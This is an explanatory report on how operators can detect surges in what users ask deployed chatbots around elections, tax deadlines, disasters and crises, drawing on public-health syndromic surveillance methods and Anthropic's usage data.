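# Detecting event-driven shifts in what users ask deployed AI models

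## What the task is and what it borrows from public health

When something happens in the world, people start asking chatbots different questions, and the company behind the chatbot may have to respond. Detecting event-driven shifts means measuring those changes in a deployed model, an AI model that the public or customers are already using. The French snap election of 2024 is a small, clear example. President Emmanuel Macron called it on June 9, with the first round set for June 30. Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, had trained its model on data that ran only through April, when nobody expected a parliamentary election before 2027. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) reports that the model therefore couldn't give accurate information about the new timing. In response, Anthropic added the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end, to the system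 prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) and to an election banner on the site. Anthropic believes this helped users understand the model's limits, but it gives no figures.

An operator in that position has to notice that users' questions have changed, decide whether the change matters, and act in time to help. Noticing was easy in France because the election was front-page news. It is much harder to know what people are asking about an event, how many are asking, and whether the answers are accurate.

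### How much warning an event gives

Some events, such as elections and tax deadlines, are usually scheduled months or years ahead. In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), US conversations about tax were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the filing deadline, as on an average day in May. They were about as common on April 15 and fell sharply on April 16. This is a surge, a temporary rise in a topic's count or share that is linked to an event. An operator can prepare for a surge like this long before it starts.

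Forecasters can name the coast a hurricane threatens days before landfall, which leaves time to check what the model tells people about evacuation and shelters. But the track may still change, and last year's figures for the same week are of little help. The French election was a scheduled event, but its date was announced only three weeks ahead.

Earthquakes and attacks come without notice. On July 29, 2025, a powerful earthquake off the coast of Russia set off tsunami alerts around the Pacific, and people in Hawaii, Japan and on the North American west coast went online for evacuation plans. Grok, the chatbot built into the social media site X, repeatedly gave users false information that Hawaii's warning had been cancelled, according to The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025). Beaty (2025), in *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications.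 Here’s how to fix that*, describes the same error. The waves took hours to cross the ocean, so people were asking while a correct answer could still help them get to higher ground.

Public health teams make a similar distinction. *From Fax to Secure File Transfer Protocol* (Elliot, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), a history of the English surveillance system by the people who run it, uses "event" for a predictable situation, such as a mass gathering, and "incident" for an unexpected hazard, such as an outbreak. This report uses "event" for both.

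### What can go wrong during a surge

The most obvious risk is that wrong or outdated answers reach more people. The number of wrong answers a day on a topic is roughly the number of conversations, times the topic share (the fraction of all conversations that concern the topic), times the error rate on that topic. An event can raise both the topic share and the error rate. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a day, 0.5% of them are about voting, and it gets 2% of those wrong. It gives 100 wrong answers a day. If the share rises to 5% and the error rate doubles to 4% because the rules have just changed, it gives 2,000. The error rates are invented, but the rise in share is realistic. Election and voting questions went from 0.51% of US Claude.ai conversations (Anthropic, *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms*, 2026) to more than 5% on Election Day (Anthropic, *Looking back on the 2026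 midterms*, 2026).

Web search, which Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* (2026) presents as one way to get past the knowledge cutoff, can help with the French problem only if the model uses it. In January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, the magazine Wired asked ChatGPT about the raid, and ChatGPT denied that it had happened. Two days after the raid, researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked the same question, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) concludes that ChatGPT was inconsistent in deciding when to search, since the model probably wasn't retrained in between. A similar problem may explain the errors recorded in OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Misinformation After Charlie Kirk Assassination* (2025), where several chatbots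 denied that the US activist had been shot or named the wrong suspects, but that entry doesn't establish the cause.

A crisis can also bring more users in distress, and a response can be factually correct but still dangerously poor for a person at risk. Many users are in distress even without a crisis. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* cites OpenAI's figure that around 0.15% of weekly users, or 1.2 million people, have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. If a disaster raised that number by a tenth, 120,000 more people would have such conversations in a week. In *Real-time emotional distress during a national trauma*, Grimland, Benatov and colleagues (2026) used the text of an Israeli chat helpline without an AI chatbot to track suicidality, depression and loneliness before and after the attack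 of October 7, 2023.

Misuse is the hardest of these to see in a total. In describing how it tests its models before elections, Anthropic separates bad answers to well-meant questions from deliberate violations of its rules. It found that requests that broke its election policies made up about 0.002% of US conversations in October 2026, or roughly one for every 250 conversations about elections or voting. If ordinary questions grew tenfold and violating ones threefold, the topic as a whole would look healthier because violations would be a smaller share of it. But the number of violations would have tripled, so an operator who cares about misuse needs to count it separately.

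### What syndromic surveillance is

Public health has worked on a similar problem for a quarter of a century. Syndromic surveillance is the daily monitoring of symptoms, calls and visits to spot health threats before anyone has confirmed a diagnosis. The English system began in 1999 as a pilot in the West Midlands, to test whether calls to a new telephone health line, NHS Direct, could show influenza sooner than the existing reports did. Elliot and colleagues recount that they could, as calls about colds and flu went up before the laboratory figures. The data arrived by weekly fax, and staff typed them into a spreadsheet.

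The same service now covers England through six national systems, which draw on sources including emergency departments, family doctors and the NHS 111 health line. Each working day, the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) analyzes data from over 200,000 patient contacts, tracks more than 140 indicators such as cough or diarrhea, and reviews over 50 counts that have crossed a statistical limit.

All of this rests on poor evidence about any one patient. Someone who calls about a fever may have influenza, some other infection or nothing much, and a laboratory test would settle the matter days later. The system gives up that certainty to gain the days. It can afford to, because a steady rate of misleading calls becomes part of the baseline, the level to expect when nothing unusual is happening. What matters is a departure from it. (An unsteady rate of misleading calls is another matter, and a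 news story about a disease can produce one.)

Surveillance is also useful when it finds no change. When an oil depot exploded at Buncefield, north of London, in 2005, a large smoke plume spread over south-east England. The surveillance team checked calls and doctors' consultations for breathing difficulty and asthma, and could reassure the people managing the incident that the smoke had had no visible effect on the public's health. The Health Protection Agency's *Syndromic Surveillance Report* (2013) lists reassurance as a separate aim, alongside early warning and "situational awareness", which means describing the extent and spread of a known incident. A chatbot operator can use daily counts for the same purposes. If a false rumor spreads about polling places, for instance, it helps the operator to know that hardly any users have asked about it.

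People review the statistical alarms before anyone acts on them. For the 2012 London Olympics, the agency had a scientist score each alarm, and a consultant epidemiologist then assessed those that still looked important. Smith, Elliot and colleagues (2016), in *Novel public health risk assessment process developed to support syndromic surveillance*, report that from July 2 to September 12 the agency analyzed 350,674 signals, which produced 4,118 statistical alarms and 122 alerts to the directors of the response. That is about 56 alarms and fewer than two alerts a day. The process spared the directors a great deal of reading, but these totals can't establish that the 3,996 alarms it held back were all harmless.

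### The basic terms

The public health vocabulary applies to chatbots with little change. In the examples below, a hypothetical operator tracks questions about voting for a year in which 10 days fall during real events and 355 are ordinary.

| Term | Meaning | Chatbot example |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The level of a count or share to expect if nothing unusual is happening | Voting questions normally make up 0.5% of a Tuesday's conversations |
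| Alarm | The statistical signal a detector gives when a count or share crosses a threshold | The share reaches 0.9% against a threshold of 0.8% |
| Alert | An alarm that has passed a first assessment and gone on to the people who decide what to do about it | An analyst rules out a counting error and reports that Tuesday's rise to the team in charge of election answers |
| Sensitivity | The proportion of real events, or event days, that a detector flags | It flags 8 of the 10 event days: 80% |
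| Specificity | The proportion of ordinary days on which it stays silent | It is silent on 337 of the 355 ordinary days: 95% |
| Positive predictive value | The proportion of alarms that correspond to a real event | Of 26 alarms, 8 are real: 31% |
| Timeliness | How soon after an event begins the detector flags it | A court moves an election date on Monday morning and the alarm comes on Tuesday evening |

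The 31% surprises most people who meet it for the first time. A detector that is right on 95% of ordinary days still produces mostly false alarms, because there are so many ordinary days on which to be wrong. Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection*, make the same point about rare outbreaks: even with high specificity, an alarm is more likely to be false than true. If $p$ is the proportion of days that belong to an event, then

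$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)}$$

and a small $p$ drags the result down whatever the quality of the detector.

The same arithmetic applies to single conversations. Epocrates, a medical reference service, describes a classifier that picks out mental-health conversations in a public collection of chatbot exchanges. Tested against 370 conversations that people had coded by hand, it had 87% sensitivity, 95% specificity and a positive predictive value of 67%. Those figures imply that about one in ten of the test conversations concerned mental health. If only one in a hundred did, as might be the case in other traffic, only about 15% of the conversations the classifier picked out would concern mental health.

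Researchers define timeliness in more than one way. Noufaily and colleagues measure it as the fraction of an outbreak that has passed before the first alarm, so a two-day delay counts for less in a long outbreak than in a short one. They report separately whether a detector caught an outbreak at all, since a detector can catch every outbreak and still miss most of the days within each.

### Where the analogy is weak

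The number of calls to a health line about fever is a rough but reliable enough measure of illness, because few people call about a fever they don't have. The number of chatbot questions on a topic is a much weaker measure of what users need. A student, a voter whose ballot was returned, and someone looking for a way to cheat may all ask how officials check signatures on mail ballots, in the same words. Anthropic found that in about two-thirds of election conversations during the week of the 2024 US election, users asked Claude to explain or analyze politics. This suggests that much of an election surge comes from interest in the news rather than a need for voting instructions, which the count alone can't distinguish.

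According to UKHSA's *Syndromic surveillance* page, readers may use its data to compare current levels with past baselines and to compare trends between areas, but not to estimate the number of cases or compare levels between areas. Chatbot operators should be even stricter about how they use their counts, because anyone in England can use the National Health Service, whereas a chatbot's users have chosen it, and different people may choose it during a crisis.

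That crowd and the product also change faster than a population's health does. Elliot and colleagues count 13 versions of England's surveillance systems and their data providers in 25 years, and the move from NHS Direct to NHS 111 in 2013 forced the team to adjust its baselines. Chatbots and their use change this much within months. Anthropic (2026) found that the share of Claude.ai conversations in which people worked along with the model, instead of handing it a whole task, had risen five percentage points to 52% since its previous report, while the company added file creation and persistent memory. By June 2026 Anthropic had reported that long-running tasks made up a growing part of Claude's use, which had been mostly conversation a year before. The Health Protection Agency advises planners of mass gatherings to have a year of past data, but a year of chatbot data may describe a different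 product, and a detector that uses it as a baseline can flag the effects of a new feature as a crisis.

Shifts in AI use can also be faster than disease outbreaks. The short outbreaks that Noufaily and colleagues simulated lasted around three weeks on average, and the quickest of the reliable methods typically detected them two or three days before the others. The tax surge peaked for only two days. On the night of the Hawaiian tsunami warning, a system that counted conversations once a day would not have had its first figures until the next morning.

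## How questions to chatbots change around elections, disasters and crises

Elections provide the clearest measurements of how an event changes what people ask chatbots. Nearly all the counts come from one product, Anthropic's Claude, whose users may differ from those of ChatGPT or Gemini. Usable figures also exist for the US tax deadline. Disasters, wars and public distress have much less evidence, so an operator has to reason from single cases and from web searches.

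### Election surges in 2024 and 2026

Anthropic reported that election-related activity made up less than 0.5% of total use of its products, rising to just over 1% in the weeks before the 2024 US presidential election. These figures combine the Claude.ai app and the programming interface (API) through which other companies build Claude into their own software.

The rise among American voters was probably larger than the rise across all use. A company that uses Claude to sort invoices sends much the same requests on Election Day as on any other day, and a user in Brazil has little reason to ask about polling places in Ohio. If a fifth of all use came from people chatting in the US, 5% of their conversations concerned the election, and nobody else mentioned it, the election would make up 1% of the total.

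The 2026 figures are easier to interpret because they cover only US conversations on Claude.ai. In October, Anthropic analyzed 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% were about elections or voting, and 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues. On Election Day, November 3, more than 5% were about elections or voting and about 10% touched on politics, according to Anthropic's review of the midterms. The share about elections or voting had grown about tenfold, while the broader political share had less than doubled.

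Politics other than elections made up about 5.2% of conversations in October (5.75 minus 0.51) and a little under 5% on Election Day. Allowing for the rounding in "about 10%", people discussed the rest of politics roughly as much as before, and election conversations accounted for the increase. An operator who watched only the broad category would have seen its share rise by about three-quarters, while the share of election questions, the ones most likely to need a correct and current answer, rose by a factor of ten.

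Sampling error is too small to change that conclusion. If all 250,000 conversations came from US users, 0.51% is about 1,275 of them, and chance would move the share by only about 0.03 percentage points either way. Comparing a week with a day is a bigger problem. Election Day was a Tuesday, and because people use Claude largely for work and study, the mix of topics may differ between a Tuesday and a Sunday. That could shift the multiple somewhat, but it is unlikely to produce a tenfold rise. Data from a week in October and a day in November are also not enough to show whether the share climbed steadily in between or jumped at the end.

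The 1% figure from 2024 and the 5% figure from 2026 cannot be compared to measure growth in voters' interest in asking Claude, because the first is an average over several weeks and all products, and the second covers one day and one product in one country. Anthropic reports that more people used Claude during the 2026 midterms than during any previous US election. With more users, the number of election conversations can rise even if their share stays the same.

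People also look for election information after the polls close. *How Americans Followed the 2026 Midterm Results* (Shearer, Lipka and Matsa, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 10,247 US adults, conducted from November 9 to 15. Nine in ten had heard about the results, and most had looked for them rather than just coming across them. Younger and older adults used very different sources. If some of that searching takes place in chatbots, an election surge will include several days of questions about who won, when people no longer need to ask where to vote.

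### What people asked for

Most people who asked Claude about the midterms wanted information, such as how to register or where candidates stood on an issue. But Anthropic found that users asking about low-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures, were much more likely to ask Claude to help them weigh the options or decide how to vote.

News reports from 2026 describe voters asking chatbots about their ballots. In a New York Times story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Mia Taylor, a voter in Los Angeles County, faced dozens of local contests, took a picture of her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. Claude at first declined to answer. Several voters in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote in the midterms* (2026) said they relied on chatbots for races further down the ballot, which got little news coverage. Others used them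 to compare candidates for governor or check viral claims. Adam Johnson, a voter in West Virginia, had ChatGPT list every race on his ballot, then spent hours discussing the candidates with it.

Such requests look rare. Anthropic found people asking whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US conversations in October, or roughly one in fifty of the conversations about elections. That figure comes from only about 25 sampled conversations, so a second sample of the same size could easily have included 15 or 35. Counting conversations also gives a question about one candidate the same weight as a photograph of a ballot with thirty contests. And if voters leave the obscure contests until they have the ballot in front of them, requests for a choice will cluster close to the vote, and a sample from early or mid-October would miss most of them.

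*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* (Free Systems, 2026) examines what Claude produced in response to political requests. Free Systems, a newsletter about AI and democracy, used the Economic Index, a public dataset in which Anthropic publishes the shares of Claude conversations on different topics. In April and May 2026, nearly half of political requests led to an explanation, compared with less than a fifth of other requests. More than 20% of political requests led to an analysis or summary, compared with about 5% of other requests. Only 3% of political requests led to advice or a recommendation.

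However, the 3% measures what Claude produced, and Claude tends not to recommend candidates. If it declines a request like Taylor's and offers a neutral comparison instead, the conversation may well be classified as analysis. Demand for advice could therefore be higher than 3%. To find out whether users have started asking for something new, an operator has to classify their requests as well as the model's responses.

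### The May 2026 primaries

A rise in political questions before an election may have other causes, such as other political news or student essays due in the same weeks. The usual remedy is a comparison group, which American primaries provide because states hold them on different dates.

Free Systems used this to estimate the effect of a primary. Eleven states held congressional primaries in May 2026, and eight of them had enough political conversations for the Economic Index to report a figure in both April and May. The comparison group was 22 states whose primaries came later. The method, called difference-in-differences, takes the change in the states that had an election and subtracts the change in the states that didn't:

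$$\text{effect} = (\text{May} - \text{April})_{\text{May primary}} - (\text{May} - \text{April})_{\text{later primary}}$$

The second bracket removes anything that affected the whole country, such as a national scandal or a new version of Claude. In the eight states, politics rose from about 0.4% to about 0.5% of conversations, while in the other 22 it barely changed. Free Systems estimates the effect at about 0.1 percentage points, or 20%. Dropping the states with June primaries from the comparison group, in case their campaigns had already begun, made no meaningful difference.

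Eight states is a small sample, and one or two unusual ones could produce a gap of a tenth of a point. Free Systems therefore ran two sets of placebo tests, which look for an effect where there shouldn't be one. The first looked at related topics, which would also have risen if the eight states had simply become more interested in the news or in money. Conversations about geopolitics, personal finance, news writing and news aggregation showed no similar increase. The second repeated the calculation for 210 topics, and only two rose more in the May-primary states than politics did, relative to their normal variation.

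If politics were a topic like any other, it would rank in the top three of 210 by chance about 1.4% of the time. This is good evidence against a fluke in the data as a whole, but weaker evidence about the cause, because the test compares politics with other topics and not the eight states with other sets of eight. A further check would be to calculate the effect for many of the nearly six million ways to divide the 30 states into groups of eight and 22, and count how often it reached 0.1 points. No test on topics can rule out that several of the eight states happened to have other political news in May. Still, the effect appears in the one topic where an election should produce it, and a real effect of roughly this size is the most likely explanation.

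If anything, the true effect was probably larger. Free Systems notes that Google searches for "primary election" had already begun to rise in the eight states in April, ahead of the other 22, and that the gap widened in May. If conversations with Claude followed the same course, the April baseline was already inflated, and subtracting it removed part of the surge. The choice of states may also have understated the effect, because the sample included only those with enough political conversations in both months. A state with few in April and many in May, the pattern a strong election effect would create, could have been excluded.

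### How a monthly average flattens a surge

Taxes are the other subject with a clear change in the Economic Index. According to Free Systems, they accounted for 0.34% of Claude conversations in April and 0.14% in May, after the filing deadline. This drop of 0.2 percentage points is twice the estimated effect of a primary on the share for politics. The difference is much larger in relative terms, since the share for taxes was 2.4 times as high in April as in May, while a primary raised the share for politics by only a fifth.

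The federal tax deadline falls on the same day in every state, so there is no comparison group. The daily figures in Anthropic's June report make up for that, because few other explanations would fit a peak in tax questions on exactly April 14 and 15.

If the two sets of tax figures cover the same topic and the same users, they also show how badly a monthly average can understate a surge at a deadline. Tax conversations peaked on April 14 at eight times May's share of 0.14%, or about 1.1% of all conversations. The average for the whole of April was 0.34%, less than two and a half times May's share.

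The primaries probably look small for the same reason. A state votes on one day in May, but the monthly figure covers the rest of the month too. If a rise of 0.1 points averaged over 31 days all came within three days, it would be a rise of about one point on each of them. In a state that started at 0.4%, politics' share would have more than tripled for those three days. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell from the monthly data whether the rise was concentrated like this or spread over the month.

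### Why the published shares for politics disagree

Free Systems found that politics made up about half a percent of US Claude conversations in the spring, while Anthropic found 5.75% in the autumn. Both figures can be right because they count different things, and the gap between them doesn't reflect an elevenfold rise in political use over the summer.

Free Systems used the category "politics and public record", which ranked 66th of 189 topics, level with home furnishing. Each conversation belongs to its main topic. Anthropic's 5.75% includes every conversation that touches on politics, public policy or social issues, with examples such as following the news, academic research and navigating government services. A student's request for help with an essay on immigration policy would count toward the 5.75%, but in the Economic Index it could easily go under homework, one of the largest topics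 there. The index also has separate topics for geopolitics and news aggregation.

It is more dangerous to confuse two different measures whose values happen to match. Politics as a main topic stood at about 0.5% in April and May, and elections or voting stood at 0.51% in October. A reader who treated these as the same series would conclude that nothing had changed in five months.

| Source | What it counts | Whose use | Period | Share |
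|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Election-related activity | All products | 2024 as a whole | Under 0.5% |
| Anthropic | Election-related activity | All products | Weeks before the 2024 US vote | Just over 1% |
| Free Systems | "Politics and public record" as the main topic | US Claude conversations | April and May 2026 | About 0.5% |
| Anthropic | Elections or voting | US Claude.ai | One week, autumn 2026 | 0.51% |
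| Anthropic | Anything touching on politics, policy or social issues | US Claude.ai | One week, autumn 2026 | 5.75% |
| Anthropic | Elections or voting | US Claude.ai | November 3, 2026 | Over 5% |
| Anthropic | Politics, broadly defined | US Claude.ai | November 3, 2026 | About 10% |

Readers can safely compare rows only if they match in everything but the period. The rows that do are the two from 2024, the two for elections or voting in 2026, and the two for politics in the broad sense, provided Anthropic defined each topic the same way in October and November.

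The same caution applies to the one forecast that outsiders published. Free Systems noticed that Oregon had the highest turnout of the states with May primaries, about 37% of adults, and the largest increase in political conversations. National turnout in November would probably be 40% to 45% of adults. If the whole country reacted as Oregon had, politics would reach about 0.7% of Claude conversations and move from 66th place to 41st. The estimate is crude, as Free Systems says, because it infers the relationship between turnout and political questions from a single state. Oregon also votes by mail, and having ballots at home for weeks may lead more voters to look things up.

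About 10% of conversations on Election Day touched on politics, which is fourteen times the forecast of about 0.7%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The forecast extends a monthly share of conversations mainly about politics, while the 10% includes any conversation that touched on politics on the peak day. The 5% share for elections or voting is a closer match in subject but still covers only one day. If that share were 5% on November 3 and 0.5% on each of the other 29 days of the month, the November average would be 0.65%. That is close to the forecast but doesn't confirm it, because the two categories are similar, not identical. Only a November figure for "politics and public record" could show whether the forecast was right.

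### What voters say in surveys

Surveys cover all chatbots at once and count people instead of conversations. In a Pew survey of 5,273 US adults from October 12 to 18, 8% said they were using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). About half of US adults use chatbots, so this is roughly one user in six.

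The breakdown appears in Lee (2026), in *AI 챗봇 선거 정보, 틀린 답보다 빠진 답이 문제다*, a Korean article on chatbots and election information. The proportion was 11% among adults under 50 and 4% among those aged 50 and over. Of the people who did use chatbots in this way:

- 76% looked for candidates' positions on issues
- 71% checked whether something they had heard or read elsewhere was accurate
- 65% looked for information about candidates' careers and lives
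- 40% wanted suggestions on how to decide their vote
- 40% asked about registration, polling places or voting by mail

These percentages describe only about 420 people, so each could be off by five points or so. Even allowing for that error, 40% is far higher than the one in fifty election conversations in which Claude's users asked whom to vote for. The figures are compatible because the survey counts people rather than conversations. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice once and for facts thirty times belongs to the 40%, though only one of their 31 conversations is a request for advice. "Suggestions on how to decide" also covers more than requests to name a candidate. An operator can use a survey of this kind to estimate how many people a bad answer might reach, and conversation data to estimate how often the model has to answer such requests.

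The overall numbers are also consistent. If one user in six asks about the election and those users spend 3% of their conversations on it, elections make up 0.5% of all conversations, which is what Anthropic measured in October. The 3% is an assumption, and the Pew respondents mostly weren't describing Claude in particular, so this only shows that the two results don't contradict each other.

The AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* describes a survey of 2,499 UK adults around the 2024 general election. Of those who used chatbots, 32% had looked for information directly relevant to their vote, equivalent to 13% of all eligible voters. That is well above the 8% in Pew's American survey, even though Pew's came two years later, when far more people regularly used chatbots.

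Several differences could account for the gap. The British survey took place around the vote itself, while Pew's ended more than two weeks before it. A general election also decides who governs, which a midterm doesn't. The wording may matter most. Information relevant to one's choice can include a question about immigration or crime that the user wouldn't describe as a question about the election, so the same person on the same day could truthfully say yes to one survey and no to the other. Neither survey is much help in detecting a surge, because each asked its question only once. Asking the same question every week through a campaign would show a rise, but too slowly for an operator who has to act within a day.

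### Disasters and wars

None of the Claude figures above covers a wildfire, a flood or a war, so an operator can't use them to plan for an earthquake the way they could use the tenfold rise for voting to plan for an election. The best-known cases are wrong answers by Grok about the tsunami warning for Hawaii and by ChatGPT about the capture of Nicolás Maduro. A wrong answer is serious however many people receive it, but it doesn't show how many people asked. In the Maduro case, the questions came from journalists and researchers who were testing the chatbots.

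A surge of questions about a local disaster would be hard to see in national data. Suppose a flood hits an area with one million of the 340 million people in the US, and its residents use a chatbot as much as everyone else. If half of their conversations that day are about the flood, those conversations make up about 0.15% of the national total, less than a third of the ordinary October level of election questions. Most of the flood questions the operator sees nationally may come from people who are safe and curious about the news. Counting by region would separate them, at least roughly, from people in the flooded area, but small areas produce small counts. Free Systems could not publish results for three of its eleven states because they had too few political conversations.

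The design of the primaries study would also work well for disasters where regional counts exist. For a wildfire, an analyst could compare counties under an evacuation order with similar counties out of the fire's path, before and after the order. This comparison would be cleaner in one respect, because an unexpected fire can't have raised the baseline in the month before. A hurricane with five days' warning could raise it, as the April campaigning did.

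Wars are harder to study in this way. When the war between Israel and Iran broke out in June 2025, people worldwide heard about it within hours, so no country could serve as an unaffected comparison group. An analyst would have to compare the topic with its own past or with topics that the war shouldn't affect. The Economic Index lists geopolitics as a separate topic, so its public data could at least show whether the topic's share changed from one month to the next. But a monthly figure would smooth out changes in the first days of a war as much as it did those around the tax deadline.

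### Conversations about suicide and distress

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is one of the few large-scale estimates of distress among chatbot users. But a single estimate can't show whether distress surges around an event. It also counts users over a week, so an operator can't compare it directly with a daily share of conversations.

The figure does help estimate how hard a change would be to detect. In a sample of 250,000 weekly users, the size of Anthropic's October sample of conversations, about 375 would fall into this group in an ordinary week. If a disaster raised the rate by a tenth, the expected number would be about 412. Chance alone makes the difference between two such weeks vary by about 28 in either direction, so an increase of 37 would not be unusual. The operator would need a much larger sample, or all the traffic,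 to be confident that the rate had changed. Election surges are so large that almost any method will find them. A surge in distress could be too small to stand out in a sample and still matter far more, because a tenth of the whole group is 120,000 people.

The Israeli helpline study by Grimland and colleagues is the closest thing to a direct measurement, but people who write to a helpline have already decided to seek help and expect a person to reply. Someone who mentions despair to a chatbot halfway through a conversation about insurance claims may never contact a helpline, so changes in helpline messages may not match changes in what people tell chatbots.

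### What web searches can stand in for

Chatbots have only a few years of history, and companies have published very little data from it, so search data are the obvious substitute. Google publishes the relative popularity of search terms by date and region, going back to 2004, which gives analysts many elections, hurricanes and wars to study.

In a well-known example from 2017, John Ayers and colleagues examined US Google searches after Netflix released *13 Reasons Why*, a drama series about a teenager's suicide. They used data from the preceding weeks to forecast how many searches would mention suicide, then compared the forecast with the actual number. Over 19 days, the actual number was 19% higher, an excess of roughly 900,000 to 1.5 million searches. They excluded searches for the film *Suicide Squad* and ended the count the day before a famous football player's suicide, which would have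 caused its own surge.

Searches for ways to die by suicide increased in those weeks, as did searches for hotlines and prevention. The total number of searches doesn't show how many came from people in danger and how many from people who wanted to help or were discussing the series, but Ayers and colleagues could at least compare individual search phrases. Their result gives operators good reason to expect that heavy coverage of a suicide will change what users ask a chatbot, and that the change can last for weeks. It doesn't show that the number of chatbot conversations would also rise by 19%.

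Search data are a more reliable guide to when people will ask a chatbot about an event than to how many will ask. Free Systems used search data to argue that interest in the primaries had started before May, which assumes only that people begin asking Claude at about the same time as they begin searching. Estimating how many will ask requires a stable ratio between searches and conversations, and there is little reason to expect one. A search engine can provide a polling place's address in seconds, while a voter with thirty unfamiliar names on a ballot has more to gain from a chatbot, so the ratio is likely to differ between those two questions even on the same day.

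People also use search engines and chatbots in sequence. Seven in ten of Pew's election users had gone to a chatbot to check something from elsewhere. In a crisis, such questions may come some hours after the searches, once rumors have had time to spread. A search is usually only a few words, so a count of searches for "evacuation route" leaves out the details a person can give a chatbot when asking what to do, such as their medication, their children and a flooded road.

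Search data also becomes a less reliable measure of interest as people move from search engines to chatbots, because searches on a topic can fall while total interest in it stays the same or rises. If voters who looked up judges on Google in 2022 asked ChatGPT in 2026, interest in judicial elections would appear to decline in the search data just when the chatbot's operator had most reason to prepare for those elections.

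## Turning private conversations into daily counts

Finding that 0.51% of conversations concern elections or voting requires reading conversations and identifying the ones that do. A company's staff can't read millions of messages a day, and most users wouldn't want them to. Anthropic has a language model read the conversations and shows its analysts only totals and general descriptions. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes this system, originally called Clio, in enough detail to trace a conversation through it.

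### From conversation to count

Suppose a woman tells Claude that her county has returned her mail ballot because the signature didn't match. She gives her name and address so Claude can draft a letter. The operator wants to add one to the day's count of conversations about voting without revealing anything about her.

The conversation must first be sampled. Tamkin and colleagues used two sampling methods. The first picks conversations at random, so each has the same chance. The second picks Claude's replies at random and then keeps one per conversation, which favors long conversations. If voting conversations averaged three replies and all others six, a true share of 5% would appear as about 2.6% under the second method. An operator who switched from the first method to the second between October and November would measure a surge at roughly half its real size.

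A model then answers questions about the conversation. The answers, which the paper calls facets, include the user's request, the language and the task. For an open-ended facet such as the request, the model writes at most two sentences and is instructed to leave out names, places and other proper nouns. The Ohio conversation might become "The user asked for help with a rejected mail ballot."

Next, Clio groups similar summaries. It converts each one into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that places summaries with similar meanings close together. K-means then divides the summaries into a chosen number of clusters. It assigns each summary to the nearest center point, moves each center to the middle of its cluster, and repeats. For each cluster, Claude reads 50 summaries from inside it and 50 similar ones from outside, then writes a title and description that distinguish the cluster from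 those similar summaries. Claude also sorts the clusters under broader headings, so an analyst can start from a few dozen subjects and work down to thousands.

Clio removes identifying detail at several points. It instructs the summarizing model to leave such detail out, and drops clusters with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Claude then checks the cluster descriptions and removes any that still contain private information.

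To get a daily series, the operator adds up the labels by day, region and language. The daily counts depend on which time zone defines the day. Tamkin and colleagues dated their samples in Coordinated Universal Time, in which November 3, 2026, ended at 7 p.m. in New York and 4 p.m. in Los Angeles, with polls still open in both. Local time is better for a surge that follows local hours. The original Clio excluded analysis by geography to protect privacy, so language was the nearest substitute for region, though a rise in Spanish conversations about a storm could come from Florida, Mexico or Spain.

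All this is cheap enough to do every day. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 at 2024 prices, nearly all of it for labeling. At that rate, processing 250,000 conversations each day would cost about $120 a day.

### How accurate the labels are

Human reviewers checked 200 of Clio's summaries against the conversations and found 96% of them accurate. The inaccurate ones usually left out some of the topics in a long conversation. The reviewers also checked 5,904 cluster assignments and found about 3% doubtful.

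In their largest test, Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages, whose topics they had chosen. Clio put 94% of the conversations in the right one of 20 categories. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English, so a large difference between languages is unlikely to come from the labeling alone. Accuracy was 84% on a second set about harmful subjects, which they attribute partly to Claude's evasiveness and partly to the poorer quality of the test conversations.

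As with the mental-health classifier, the accuracy is less reassuring for a rare topic. If the error rates were the same and the errors were spread evenly among the 20 categories, about two in five of the conversations labeled with a topic that makes up 0.5% of all conversations would be about something else.

The test also left out recent news, which Tamkin and colleagues list among the things a summarizing model may miss. This difficulty matters most during an event. A model trained before the capture of Nicolás Maduro might label a question about it as fiction, and the count would be too low on the day the operator needed it.

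### What Anthropic added in 2026

Clio is now called Anthropic Insights. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups use it: one at Stanford, one at Oxford, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each group chose its own questions about roughly 250,000 conversations and received only the aggregated answers.

The results depended heavily on how those questions were worded. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the company removed all the results for one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had made them misleading. Claude will also answer a question that doesn't fit the conversation. If an operator asked "Which disaster is this user worried about?" without offering "none" as an answer, Claude could name a disaster even when the user had only asked about cooking.

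Anthropic's researchers revise their questions many times over several weeks. That is too slow when an earthquake strikes, so an operator should write and test general questions in advance, such as whether the user is asking what to do about a natural disaster that is happening now.

Earlier editions of the Economic Index each drew on a seven-day sample, which could show a surge only if the event fell in that week. For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic sampled conversations every day and could track use by the hour. Requests for news peaked at 7 a.m. and requests for sleep advice around 5 a.m., while recipe requests at 6 p.m. were 2.3 times their average.

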